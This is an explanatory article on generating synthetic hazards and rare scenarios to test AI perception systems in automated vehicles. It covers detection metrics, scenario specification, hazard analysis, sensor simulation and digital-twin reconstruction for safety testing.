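# Synthetic hazards for testing AI perception: generating rare scenarios and measuring their coverage, difficulty and plausibility

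## Why rare hazards are generated, and what a perception test measures

A perception system is software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects and their positions. Driverless cars, automated trains, aircraft landing aids and programs that mark tumours in medical scans all depend on one. Engineers train and test these systems mostly on recordings of the real world, which contain plenty of ordinary traffic in ordinary weather but very little dense fog, deep floodwater or data from half-broken sensors. Engineers therefore create synthetic hazards, which are dangerous objects, events, weather conditions or sensor failures produced with a simulator, a generative model or a program that corrupts real recordings. Most of the published evidence on how well this works comes from driving.

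### From sensor data to a list of objects

Automated vehicles typically carry cameras, lidars and radars, which have different weaknesses. A camera records colour and enough fine detail for software to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but it doesn't measure distance directly, and glare, darkness and bad weather quickly degrade its image. A lidar sends out laser pulses and typically times their reflections. A pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres out and 60 metres back, and many such measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Fog and rain scatter the pulses, dark surfaces absorb them, and distant objects return few points. A radar transmits radio waves, usually at 77 to 79 GHz, and measures the range, speed and angle of whatever reflects them. Darkness and weather have little effect on it, but a signal that bounces off a wall on its way back can produce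 a ghost object where there is nothing. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews these weaknesses sensor by sensor.

In a typical design, a neural network processes each frame (one camera image or one lidar point cloud) and proposes boxes around likely objects, each with a class label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes below some confidence threshold, merges the results from different sensors, and follows objects from frame to frame to estimate their speed. The result is a list of objects, such as a car 42 metres ahead moving at 12 metres per second and a pedestrian on the right kerb. A planner then chooses a path and speed from that list, and a controller steers and brakes. Some newer systems skip these stages. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues,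 2026) describes "end-to-end" designs, in which a learned model maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Such a system may not output an object list, in which case testers can only score its driving.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides errors in a list of detected objects into errors of existence, state and classification. An existence error is either a missed object (a false negative) or a reported object that isn't there (a false positive, or ghost). A state error is a wrong position, size or speed. A classification error is a wrong label, such as "cyclist" for a pedestrian. Missed objects have led to deaths. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites fatal accidents including one in which a Tesla's Autopilot system failed to detect a truck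 against a bright sky. False objects are also dangerous, because a car may brake hard for nothing with traffic close behind.

### Scoring the list

To score an object list, testers need a reference, usually boxes that human annotators draw around the real objects. They also need a rule for when a detection matches one of those boxes. The common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For example, a car viewed from above might be 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the detected box might be the same size but 1 metre too far forward. The boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6.

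Whether an overlap of 0.6 counts as a correct detection depends on the convention used. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, count a lidar detection of a car as correct at 0.5 or above. The benchmark of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, requires 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes, another driving dataset, matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead. Under the KITTI rule, the misplaced box counts as a false object and the car beneath it counts as missed, so the detector is charged with two errors.

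Once every detection is either right or wrong, two ratios follow. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the system found, so the miss rate is 1 minus recall. Suppose a test contains five real cars and the detector outputs six boxes. Sorted by confidence, they might look like this:

| Confidence | Matches a real car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
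|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.50 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.30 | yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.6, the planner receives the first four boxes, at a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises recall to 0.80 but adds a second false object. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number. In its simplest form, it adds up the precision at each row where the detector finds another real car and divides by the number of real cars: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 5, or about 0.68. The fifth car, which the detector never found, adds nothing to the sum. Benchmarks share this idea but differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve.

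Averages like these barely reflect rare hazards. If a test set has 10,000 objects and 20 of them are in dense fog, a detector that misses all 20 loses only 0.2 percentage points of recall. Performance can also differ greatly between common conditions. Patel and Jung found that 34% of their detector's car detections on KITTI were wrong within about 35 metres, and 76% were wrong beyond that. On nuScenes, the share rose from 33% in clear daylight to 42% in rain. These shares are high partly because they kept boxes with confidence as low as 0.1. The rain scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not explain the whole increase. A single score for the whole dataset would not show any of these differences, so measuring how well a detector works in fog requires computing recall separately for objects in fog.

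### Hazards, scenarios and triggering conditions

The choice of which conditions to score separately depends first on where the system is supposed to work. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as road types, weather and light. The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how developers should specify an ODD. A shuttle that runs only on a campus, by day and in dry weather, does not need a test on an icy motorway at night, but it may need one to check that it stops when rain starts.

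Within the ODD, hazards, scenarios and frames are different units, and test reports can mislead if they mix them up. A hazard here means the dangerous thing itself, such as a flooded road. (Safety standards often use the word for the danger that a vehicle's own behaviour creates.) The vocabulary standard ISO 34501 (ISO, 2022) defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of everything present. In its example, a pedestrian starts to cross while a car approaches at a set speed, and the car should slow and stop until the pedestrian has reached the other side. A frame is what one sensor records at one moment in a scenario. One flooded street can therefore appear in many scenarios, and each scenario can yield hundreds of frames.

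A hazard becomes a triggering condition when it causes a hazardous response from a system that is working as built. The term comes from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2025) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. *What's Really Different with AI* (2025) works through the example of a pedestrian hidden from the car's sensors. Faults, such as a dead pixel or a failing laser, fall under a different standard, ISO 26262. Possenti and colleagues make the same distinction, treating hardware, calibration and software problems as faults in the strict sense and environmental interference as a matter for ISO 21448. Perception tests need to cover both, since either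 can corrupt the object list.

Triggering conditions are specific to a particular system, and they need not involve a perception error. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood washed it into a creek, according to *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026); no one was injured. A test that measured only detection recall on floodwater would have counted this encounter as a success. Waymo restricted operations the same day when and where the flood risk was higher, in effect narrowing the ODD, and then recalled 3,791 driving systems (NHTSA,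 2026).

### Recordings and closed loops

A test in which the car's response affects what happens next would have caught it. In open-loop testing, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the perception system and compare its object list with the reference. The system's output cannot change the next frame, so the test is cheap and exactly repeatable, and engineers can run ten versions of the software on identical data. In closed-loop testing, the output drives a planner and a real or simulated vehicle, whose motion determines the next sensor data.

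A late detection has different effects in a recording and in a closed loop. Suppose a human driver brakes for a pedestrian during a recording. A detector that finds the pedestrian half a second late still receives frames from a car that is already slowing down, and its recall drops by a few frames. In a closed loop at 15 metres per second, the same delay means the car travels 7.5 metres further before it starts to brake. Other errors lower the frame scores but may not change how the car drives, such as a one-frame dropout that tracking bridges. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which offline and online tests identified different inputs as causes of failure.

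In closed-loop testing, as soon as the car under test leaves the path of the recording car, it needs sensor data that nobody recorded. Someone has to collect that data by driving a real car on a test track or public road, or a computer has to generate it.

### Why more driving does not settle it

Without generated hazards, a developer would have to drive until enough real ones turned up, and the number needed is large. Showing with 95% confidence that a system misses a certain hazard less than 1% of the time takes at least 299 independent encounters without a miss. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of no misses in *n* encounters would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at 299. The number of encounters needed is about 3 divided by the miss-rate limit, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. If the system misses once, the number needed for the 1% limit rises to 473.

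If the hazard appears once per 100,000 km, 299 encounters take about 30 million km. A hundred cars that each cover 100,000 km a year would need three years to test this one hazard. If engineers retrain the detector in the second year, they may have to start again, because the earlier encounters tested different software. For a small change elsewhere in the car, they could perhaps argue that the old evidence still holds. *Certified Control* (2021) says that it would take 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, whose rate is about one death per 100 million miles, and that a change to the code invalidates the record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworks this type of calculation with several Bayesian methods and finds the mileage "prohibitively high" under all of them. A big enough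 fleet can eventually cover such distances, but total distance is a poor guide to how often the fleet has met one particular hazard.

The need for independence makes the problem worse. A car that drives through one fog bank may record thousands of frames, but they show the same fog, the same road and much the same traffic, so they are closer to one encounter than to thousands. Patel and Jung ran 240 checks on whether a limit on wrong detections that was met under one condition was also met under another. They got a definite answer from 168 of the checks when they counted each frame as independent, but from only 5 when they counted whole recorded sequences. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, just 24 of them in daytime rain, so it could not reach 299 even with a perfect result on every sequence.

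Some dangerous conditions are common. In its investigation of nine crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation". But a test often needs a combination of conditions, such as low sun, a wet road and a child stepping out from behind a van, and combinations quickly become rarer as conditions are added. Waiting for them on public roads also exposes other people to the failures the test is meant to find.

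A simulator can produce 299 flooded roads overnight and repeat them after every software update, with nobody at risk. But the 299-encounter bound holds only for encounters drawn from the same mix of situations that the claim covers, and a generator draws from the mix its builders gave it. A run with no misses therefore limits the miss rate only on generated floods. Extending that limit to real floods takes further evidence about the reality gap, the difference between a simulated test and the corresponding real situation. The result needs that evidence before it can support a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

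A count of generated scenarios means little unless we also know the set's coverage, difficulty and plausibility. Coverage may be poor even in a large set, since 299 fog scenes may all show the same grey car at the same distance. The scenes may also be too easy. If the fog is thin enough for any detector to cope with, the test will find no failures and we will learn nothing from it. Finally, the scenes may be implausible. A generator may render fog that hides nearby objects more than distant ones, which no camera would ever record, and a detector's failure there may have no counterpart on the road.

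## Turning a hazard into a scenario that can be tested

"A flooded road" is too vague to run as a test. To simulate it, engineers must specify how deep the water is, how much of the lane it covers and how fast the car approaches. They usually begin by analysing what could go wrong and listing possible triggering conditions. They then give each condition parameters with ranges and probabilities, and exclude impossible combinations. Finally, they fix a value for every parameter, which gives a concrete scenario, and choose the rule for judging whether the system passes.

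### Finding hazards by expert analysis

Many hazard analyses of perception build on HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), which the chemical industry developed in the early 1970s. A team combines a parameter of an item with a guide word to describe a deviation, then asks what would cause the deviation and what harm it could do. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives an example in which the item is a valve, the parameter is flow and the guide word is "too much".

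Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), applied the method to computer vision. They divided a generic vision system into locations, such as the light sources, and asked what each pairing of parameter and guide word could mean there. In the public *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, the combination of "light sources", "number" and "more" produces two risks: the whole image may be overexposed, or there may be too few shadows for an algorithm that relies on them. Nine vision experts needed a year to write the first 900 or so entries, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. Because the list describes no particular product, each entry is only a candidate triggering condition. The checklist also doesn't cover what the car is doing at the time, although an overexposed frame matters more at a busy crossing than on an empty road.

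Scenario-based hazard and fault analysis (SHFA) starts instead from what the car is meant to do. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a thesis written with Volkswagen, applies it to a car passing a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane. The car should follow its lane at constant speed. The method uses guide words to derive hazardous alternatives to this behavior, such as an unintended stop with another vehicle close behind. Experts then fill in a table that pairs scene elements with stages of the driving system, looking for anything that could cause the stop. They suggested that a sloping road might produce radar echoes that look like an object, and that software might misjudge the outline of a cyclist touching a bike rack.

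Sixteen experts tried SHFA in four workshops, on ten scenes from a drive through Hamburg, and found 122 conditions. Only 15 of these appeared in more than one scene, so more scenes would probably have added many new conditions. The method is slow to learn. In the last workshop, the experts found 20 conditions in one scene and then 43 in a short session that used the table without any scene, although they had practised by then. Like any expert analysis, SHFA misses whatever the experts don't think of, and Zhu accepts that it cannot prove a list complete.

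### From a description to fixed values

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range and preferably a probability distribution. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one value.

One of Zhu's case studies shows all three levels. At the functional level, the test car follows another car on a two-lane road while an oncoming car pulls out to overtake a stationary vehicle. At the logical level, speeds range from 0 to 50 km/h and the road is 150 to 500 m long. In the first concrete scenario, the overtaking car starts at the 190 m mark, drives towards the test car at 9 m/s and pulls out at the 150 m mark.

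Some combinations within these ranges make no sense. The car ahead of the test car starts at 120 m and moves at 8.33 m/s, and it must pass the 150 m mark before the overtaking car enters its lane. At 9 m/s the overtaking car takes 4.4 seconds to get there, by which time the car ahead has reached 157 m. At 12 m/s it would take 3.3 seconds, and the two cars would meet head-on at about 148 m. Zhu excludes that combination with an inequality linking starting position and speed.

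Zhu ran three concrete scenarios on Apollo, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator, with "no collision" as the rule for passing:

| Overtaking car starts at | Its speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 190 m | 9 m/s | test car stops 16.3 m away |
| 190 m | 11.1 m/s | test car stops 5.6 m away |
| 210 m | 11.1 m/s | collision |

The second run was a near miss, but the rule counts it as a pass. The overtaking car started furthest away in the third run, yet this run was the hardest because the test car had more time to close the gap before the other car pulled out. Such effects are hard to guess, which is one reason to use search algorithms to choose values. Apollo received perfect information about its surroundings, so these runs tested its planning and not its perception.

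Zhu adds a difficult condition only to a scenario that the system has already passed without it. If a car follows a cyclist safely in dry weather and fails in rain, the rain is the likely cause. Some pairings are impossible. For example, a right-of-way sign cannot be hidden on a road that has no sign. Zhu paired 12 conditions with 16 scenarios, and 94 of the 192 pairings met the compatibility rules.

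### Layers of a road scene

To avoid forgetting parts of a scene, engineers often describe it in six layers. Zhu uses them to sort scene elements before the analysis. A flooded street might look like this:

| Layer | Contents | In a flooded street |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | road network, markings and signs | a two-lane road with kerbs and a dip |
| 2 | roadside structures | trees, street lights |
| 3 | temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | a warning barrier |
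| 4 | moving objects | an oncoming van |
| 5 | environmental conditions | rain, darkness, standing water |
| 6 | digital information | a flood alert sent to the car |

The layers describe one scene, while an ODD taxonomy describes all the conditions the system must be able to handle. ISO 34503 sorts these into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, each subdivided further. Developers can then state, for instance, the heaviest rain in which a shuttle may operate. Zhu recommends describing triggering conditions in the same vocabulary as the ODD. Testers can then see which parts of the ODD have no known hazards, and a hazard that fits no category may reveal a gap in the ODD.

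### Scenario languages

The scenario must be written in a format that the simulator can execute. A common choice is OpenSCENARIO, published by the industry standards body ASAM. A file in its XML version lists the road users, their starting positions and speeds, and the actions each one takes when some condition becomes true. For example, it might place the test car 100 m before the water at 14 m/s and a van in the opposite lane, and make the van brake once the car is 40 m from the water. A separate file usually describes the road.

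Scenic, a programming language for scenarios, is better suited to the logical level. A user might place the car anywhere from 60 to 120 m before the water, make shallow water more likely than deep water, and require the van to be visible from the car. Scenic draws random values, discards draws that break a requirement, and sends the rest to a simulator. The newer, programming-style version of OpenSCENARIO can also express ranges and constraints.

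Neither language produces sensor data. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) links simulator formats like these with tests of planning and control, whereas perception tests need the camera images or lidar points derived from a scenario. A perfectly specified flood scenario is therefore no use for testing perception if the simulator renders water badly.

### Hazards from records

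Analysts can take hazards from incident records instead of imagining them. In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A flood test therefore has to penalize needless stops as well as driving into deep water. Waymo also issued a recall after robotaxis passed ramp-closure signs and entered motorway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

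Scenarios can also come from disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the automated system. Zhu built a program that converts disengagements into OpenSCENARIO files, using ten-second recordings from Volkswagen prototypes in Hamburg. It takes the object list the car produced at the time, corrects implausible sizes, removes irrelevant objects and false detections, and joins broken tracks. In ten validation recordings, it kept every relevant object and cut the number of objects per recording from 39–163 to 4–11.

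This cleaning can remove details that perception tests need. The reconstruction omits both pedestrians the car never detected and false detections that made it brake. Zhu suggests that engineers should suspect perception if the failure disappears when the cleaned scenario is replayed. But the object list records only positions, speeds, sizes and classes, not weather or water, so a takeover at a flooded junction would probably be reconstructed as ordinary traffic on a dry road.

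Records also cover only events that have already happened. Reports of crashes by human drivers are further biased because they leave out situations that people handle easily but automated cars do not.

### Scenarios written by language models

Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a language model to turn the results of a hazard analysis into Python code for CARLA. Their input template specifies the type of scenario, the road users, the environment, the triggering event and the parameter ranges. For a pedestrian crossing, the car's speed ranges from 20 to 50 km/h and the pedestrian's from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s. Across 200 generated scenarios, they reported 94.2% syntax correctness, 91.5% agreement with the description and 89.3% completeness. This saves programming time, but the hazards still come from the analysis, and code that runs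 can still describe the wrong scene.

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use a language model to generate the scenarios too. The model runs on a laptop. It takes the system's requirements and a description of its environment, then produces a layout of obstacles, waypoints and goals. A second model checks the layout for problems, and the first revises it. After a simulated run, the program either generates variations on a scenario that caused trouble or tries something new. Hodge and colleagues found more edge cases and hazards this way than with the baseline generators.

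A fluently described scenario may still be physically impossible. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn of trajectories that no vehicle could follow. Running the scenario in a simulator with realistic vehicle physics should expose many of these. Hazards that people have rarely written about are a harder problem, because a language model is probably less likely to generate them and a second model trained on similar text may not detect that they are missing.

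### Plain cubes as obstacles

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) used cubes to represent obstacles on a railway track instead of listing every object that might lie there. They tested software for a shunting locomotive in a simulated copy of a Munich freight yard. They limited the test to a "micro-ODD", a small part of the full ODD, which covered one route between two tracks around midday in clear weather. The cubes had edges from 0.5 m, the smallest object the system must recognize, to 3 m, roughly the size of a freight wagon. The same cube can stand for a deer or a fallen crate because the software only has to detect that something is in the way.

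The locomotive had to stop safely before a cube on its own track and carry on if the cube was on a neighbouring one. Schäfer and Cichon combined eight scenario variations with seven cube sizes, including no cube, for 56 runs. In most variations the software handled cubes smaller than 2 m. With its default settings, however, it failed to group the lidar points of larger cubes into an object, which a test with only small, supposedly difficult obstacles would have missed.

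Other failures had nothing to do with detection. The locomotive stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track because its map used only 27 points for 1.5 km of track and put the curves in the wrong place. With no cube present, it drove past its destination because the software had no function for stopping there. A pass/fail rule based on the vehicle's behaviour catches such faults, but engineers then have to work out which component caused them. Tests with cubes also cannot show how the software handles a thin cable, a dark, poorly reflecting surface, or a hazard that lies flat on the ground, such as water.

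### An example: standing water on a road

Suppose a car approaches standing water in a lane 3.5 m wide. The test has five parameters with four levels each. The values are illustrative:

| Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water depth | 2 cm | 8 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| Share of the lane covered | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Light | daylight | low sun | night, street lights | night, no street lights |
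| Rain rate | none | 2 mm/h | 10 mm/h | 50 mm/h |
| Approach speed | 20 km/h | 35 km/h | 50 km/h | 65 km/h |

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. Whether all of them are possible depends on the road. If the surface slopes evenly towards the kerb by 2.5 cm per metre, water 20 cm deep at the kerb spreads 8 m and covers the whole lane, so a constraint would have to exclude combinations where water this deep covers only part of the lane. The example assumes a damaged road with sunken patches, where deep water can fill just part of a lane, so it keeps all 1,024.

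The pass/fail rule assumes that the car is 1.9 m wide and can safely drive through 10 cm of water. In 384 combinations, the water is 20 or 50 cm deep and covers at least half the lane, so the car cannot fit past it and must stop before the edge. In the other 640, the car must drive through shallow water or past a narrow deep patch without stopping. A car that stops at every puddle therefore fails 640 tests, and one that never stops fails at least 384.

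A test of perception alone needs a different rule. The perception system passes if it reports the deep water while the car still has room to stop before reaching it. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², the car needs about 7 m to stop from 20 km/h and 50 m from 65 km/h.

Following Zhu's approach, testers would first run the 64 combinations of light, rain and speed with no standing water. If the car already stops for no reason in heavy rain at night, a similar stop in the flood test is weak evidence of how it handles water.

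The 1,024 combinations are not equally likely on real roads. Suppose the system fails every test at the highest rain rate and passes all the others. It fails 25% of the combinations, but if 2% of real encounters with standing water involve such heavy rain, it would fail in about 2% of those encounters. Testers can run every combination once to find out which ones the system fails, but to estimate how often it will fail on real roads, they also need to know how likely each combination is.

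## Simulators and digital twins

Each of the 1,024 tests in the standing-water example needs matching sensor data, such as a camera image and a lidar point cloud of the flooded lane. A physics-based simulator computes this data from a three-dimensional model of the scene. Engineers can design the scene from scratch or copy a real place. A model that copies a real place is called a digital twin.

### Simulating a camera

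The scene model stores the shape and position of every surface. In CARLA, a map in the OpenDRIVE format defines the roads and a library supplies vehicles and buildings, according to *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2021). Each surface also has a material, which determines how much light it reflects, in what colours and in which directions. A wet road may differ from a dry one only in its material.

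A ray tracer computes an image by following light backwards. It sends a ray from the camera through each pixel, finds the first surface the ray hits, and works out how much light that point receives and reflects towards the camera. To show a van's reflection in a puddle, it follows a second ray from the water to the van. Many simulators save time with rasterization, which projects surfaces straight onto the image and approximates shadows and reflections. This approximation could make a flood test unreliable, because reflections help distinguish standing water from wet asphalt.

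The result is the image of an ideal pinhole camera, with everything in focus and no noise. Chen, Batagoda and Negrut (2025), in *DiffPhysCam*, add the effects of a real lens and sensor step by step:

1. **Distortion.** The lens bends the rays, so a straight kerb curves near the edge of the image.
2. **Vignetting.** Brightness falls with the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the lens axis. A point 30° off the axis gets 56% as much light as one at the centre.
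3. **Defocus.** A point away from the focus distance blurs into a disc *f*²|*d* − *U*| / (*N C d* (*U* − *f*)) pixels wide. Here *f* is the focal length, *d* the point's distance, *U* the focus distance, *N* the f-number and *C* the pixel size. With a 6 mm lens at f/2, 3-micrometre pixels and focus at 20 m, a point 2 m away becomes a disc 2.7 pixels wide. A speck of dirt on a windscreen 5 cm away becomes one about 120 pixels wide.
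4. **Exposure.** The light collected is proportional to the exposure time and inversely proportional to the square of the f-number, so going from f/2 to f/4 leaves a quarter of it.
5. **Noise.** The sensor adds random variation, which is most visible in dark scenes.

Chen and colleagues tune these steps using experiments with a real camera, but the steps still leave out diffraction, colour fringing, most other lens aberrations, and the flare and haze caused by light bouncing between lens elements. Flare and haze are among the main reasons low sun is dangerous, so a simulated low-sun test without them may be too easy. Automotive simulation more generally lacks realistic aberrations, according to *SOLAS* (2025).

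### Simulating lidar and radar

For lidar, the simulator casts a ray for each laser pulse and records where it first hits a surface. It should also calculate the strength of the return, because a real lidar doesn't register very weak returns. *NIDAR* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) models this strength as sensor gain × reflectance × attenuation, plus noise. Reflectance depends on the material, the laser's wavelength and the angle at which the pulse hits. Attenuation depends on distance and angle. *PyGemini* (2025), a simulator for ships, also models beam spread and losses in the air, and drops returns below a threshold.

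Zhang and colleagues point out that simulators built on game engines usually omit the strength of lidar returns or approximate it crudely. By default, CARLA weakens the signal by about 0.4% per metre, deletes 45% of the points at random, and then deletes some of the weakest remaining points. None of these settings accounts for material, so a black tyre on the road would lose no more points than a white box in the same place, even though a real lidar may barely detect the tyre.

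Radar is harder to simulate. The most accurate method solves Maxwell's equations for the radio waves, but it takes too much computation for everyday use, according to *RadarSplat* (2025). Most simulators trace rays instead. To reproduce ghost objects, they have to include multipath, in which a signal reflects more than once. If a signal travels 30 m to a car and returns by way of a wall along a 34 m path, the radar halves the total and reports an object 32 m away, in the direction of the wall. A program that stops each ray at the first surface cannot produce this ghost.

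CARLA's own radar casts rays in random directions and returns the points they hit, with no noise, signal processing or materials, according to Srivastava, Li and colleagues in *A Realistic Radar Simulator for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in CARLA*. Their replacement starts from simulated lidar points and uses each point's object class to estimate how its material reflects radio waves. Driving models trained with this radar and a camera scored 78 to 79 out of 100 in CARLA, compared with 77 for lidar and a camera. Because training and testing used the same simulator, these scores are weak evidence of how closely the simulated radar resembles a real one. Srivastava and colleagues rely instead on earlier tests of the underlying method against real radar data.

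Material data is often missing. *Multimodal-Wireless* (2025) moved CARLA's towns into a program that traces radio waves, and had to assign its own materials to the surfaces. Without this data, a roadside barrier might look right in simulated camera images but reflect radar like the wrong material.

Simulators store the position and size of every object, so they can generate the reference bounding boxes without human annotators. They can also record things that an annotator could not judge from an image, such as the depth of water. But the stored scene includes objects that are completely hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a van. Testers therefore need a rule for how visible an object must be to count, or they will penalise the detector for missing people its sensors could not have detected.

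### Copying a real place

Some digital twins receive live data from the real thing, but a perception test usually needs only a fixed copy. Maps provide the layout of lanes and signs. Laser scans add precise shapes but little information about colour or material. Chen and colleagues recover materials with inverse rendering, in which a program estimates the shapes and materials, renders an image, compares it with a photograph, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference. They copied a small outdoor scene this way and drove a virtual ground vehicle through it.

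Driving logs contain many images with known camera positions, and two common methods turn them into a 3D scene. One trains a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. To compute a pixel, the program samples points along a ray and adds up their colours, giving dense points more weight and points hidden behind them less. Training adjusts the network until the computed images match the recorded ones.

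3D Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft, semi-transparent blobs called Gaussians. Each has a centre, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. The program projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back. If a blob with opacity 0.6 lies in front of one with opacity 0.5, the pixel takes 60% of its colour from the front blob, 20% from the one behind it, and 20% from whatever is further back. This is usually faster than rendering with a neural radiance field (NeRF). In *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026), rendering a scenario took 35 seconds with Gaussians and about 90 with a NeRF.

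Both methods can produce very realistic images of a street as it was when it was recorded. But the colours usually include the light and shadows of that day, so engineers cannot simply switch the scene to night. They also cannot reconstruct a flood from a recording of a dry street.

### Adding, moving and removing vehicles

To edit the traffic, engineers need a reconstruction that separates vehicles from the background. Street Gaussians, the method used in CriticalScenes, gives each recorded vehicle its own group of Gaussians. Engineers move a vehicle by giving its group a new position and heading at each moment, and remove it by deleting the group. Deleting a parked car may leave a hole, because no camera recorded the road underneath. Rigid groups don't suit pedestrians, whose limbs move. *Apollo World* (2026) lists deformable methods for such cases.

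*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds new vehicles from a library of ten Gaussian models and corrects the colour casts left over from the places where the originals were recorded. It then passes the frames in which the new vehicle is clearly visible through a generative model that blends it into the scene. If the lighting still looks wrong, the test result is hard to interpret, because the vehicle's odd appearance could make a detector either miss it or find it more easily.

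### Leaving the recorded route

A reconstruction can match every recorded image and still have the wrong geometry. Suppose a car drives straight towards a sign 20 m ahead, and the reconstruction places a slightly larger sign at 25 m. From the recorded position, the two look the same. If the camera moves 3 m to the left, the real sign shifts further across the image than the reconstructed one. For a camera with a 60° field of view and images 1,920 pixels wide, the difference is about 50 pixels.

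In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), reconstructed traffic signs no longer lined up with their positions on a detailed map once the camera moved sideways. In *GA-Drive* (2026), four reconstruction methods showed obvious flaws after a shift of 3 m, less than the width of a typical lane. Reconstruction is especially difficult at the edges of objects that hide others and on surfaces with little texture, according to *GeoDrive* (2025). A smooth sheet of water would probably cause similar problems.

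Image quality can drop even without a sideways shift. In RiskStage, mean squared pixel error was roughly 12 times as high for views held out of the reconstruction as for the images used to build it.

This weakness is a problem for safety tests, because a car that swerves to avoid a collision leaves the recorded route just when the images matter most. Recording repeated drives in different lanes can fill some of the gaps, and many developers also use a generative model to repair the rendered images. But a repaired image may look convincing while showing a kerb in the wrong place, so testers should check it against real images. *RGE-GS* (2025) uses a dataset that allows this check because it includes real recordings from one and two lanes away.

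### How many scenarios survive

Theocharous and colleagues used reconstruction to turn ordinary nuScenes recordings into near-collisions. Their program picks a point that the recording car reaches 5 to 15 seconds later, then chooses another vehicle from the scene that the cameras recorded from suitable angles. It plans a path that brings this vehicle to the same point at the same time, so that the car will crash if it continues as recorded. It also plans a way to avoid the crash by steering or braking. They reported these results in November 2026:

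| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted interactions | 1,060 | – |
| Feasible path for the other vehicle | 979 | 92.4% |
| Selected for rendering | 259 | 26.5% |
| Accepted after quality checks | 188 | 72.6% |

The biggest drop came when the program selected 259 of the feasible interactions to keep the set diverse, so it is not a failure rate. The later rejections are more informative, because 71 of the 259 selected scenarios, more than a quarter, failed the final checks even though the program had already screened for vehicles it could render well.

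The 53 source scenes took a median of 59.2 minutes each to reconstruct, and each further scenario took about 2.8 minutes. Spreading the reconstruction time over the accepted scenarios gives about 19.5 minutes each. Including the processing time for rejected attempts raises this to about 22 minutes, not counting the time people spent looking for badly rendered images.

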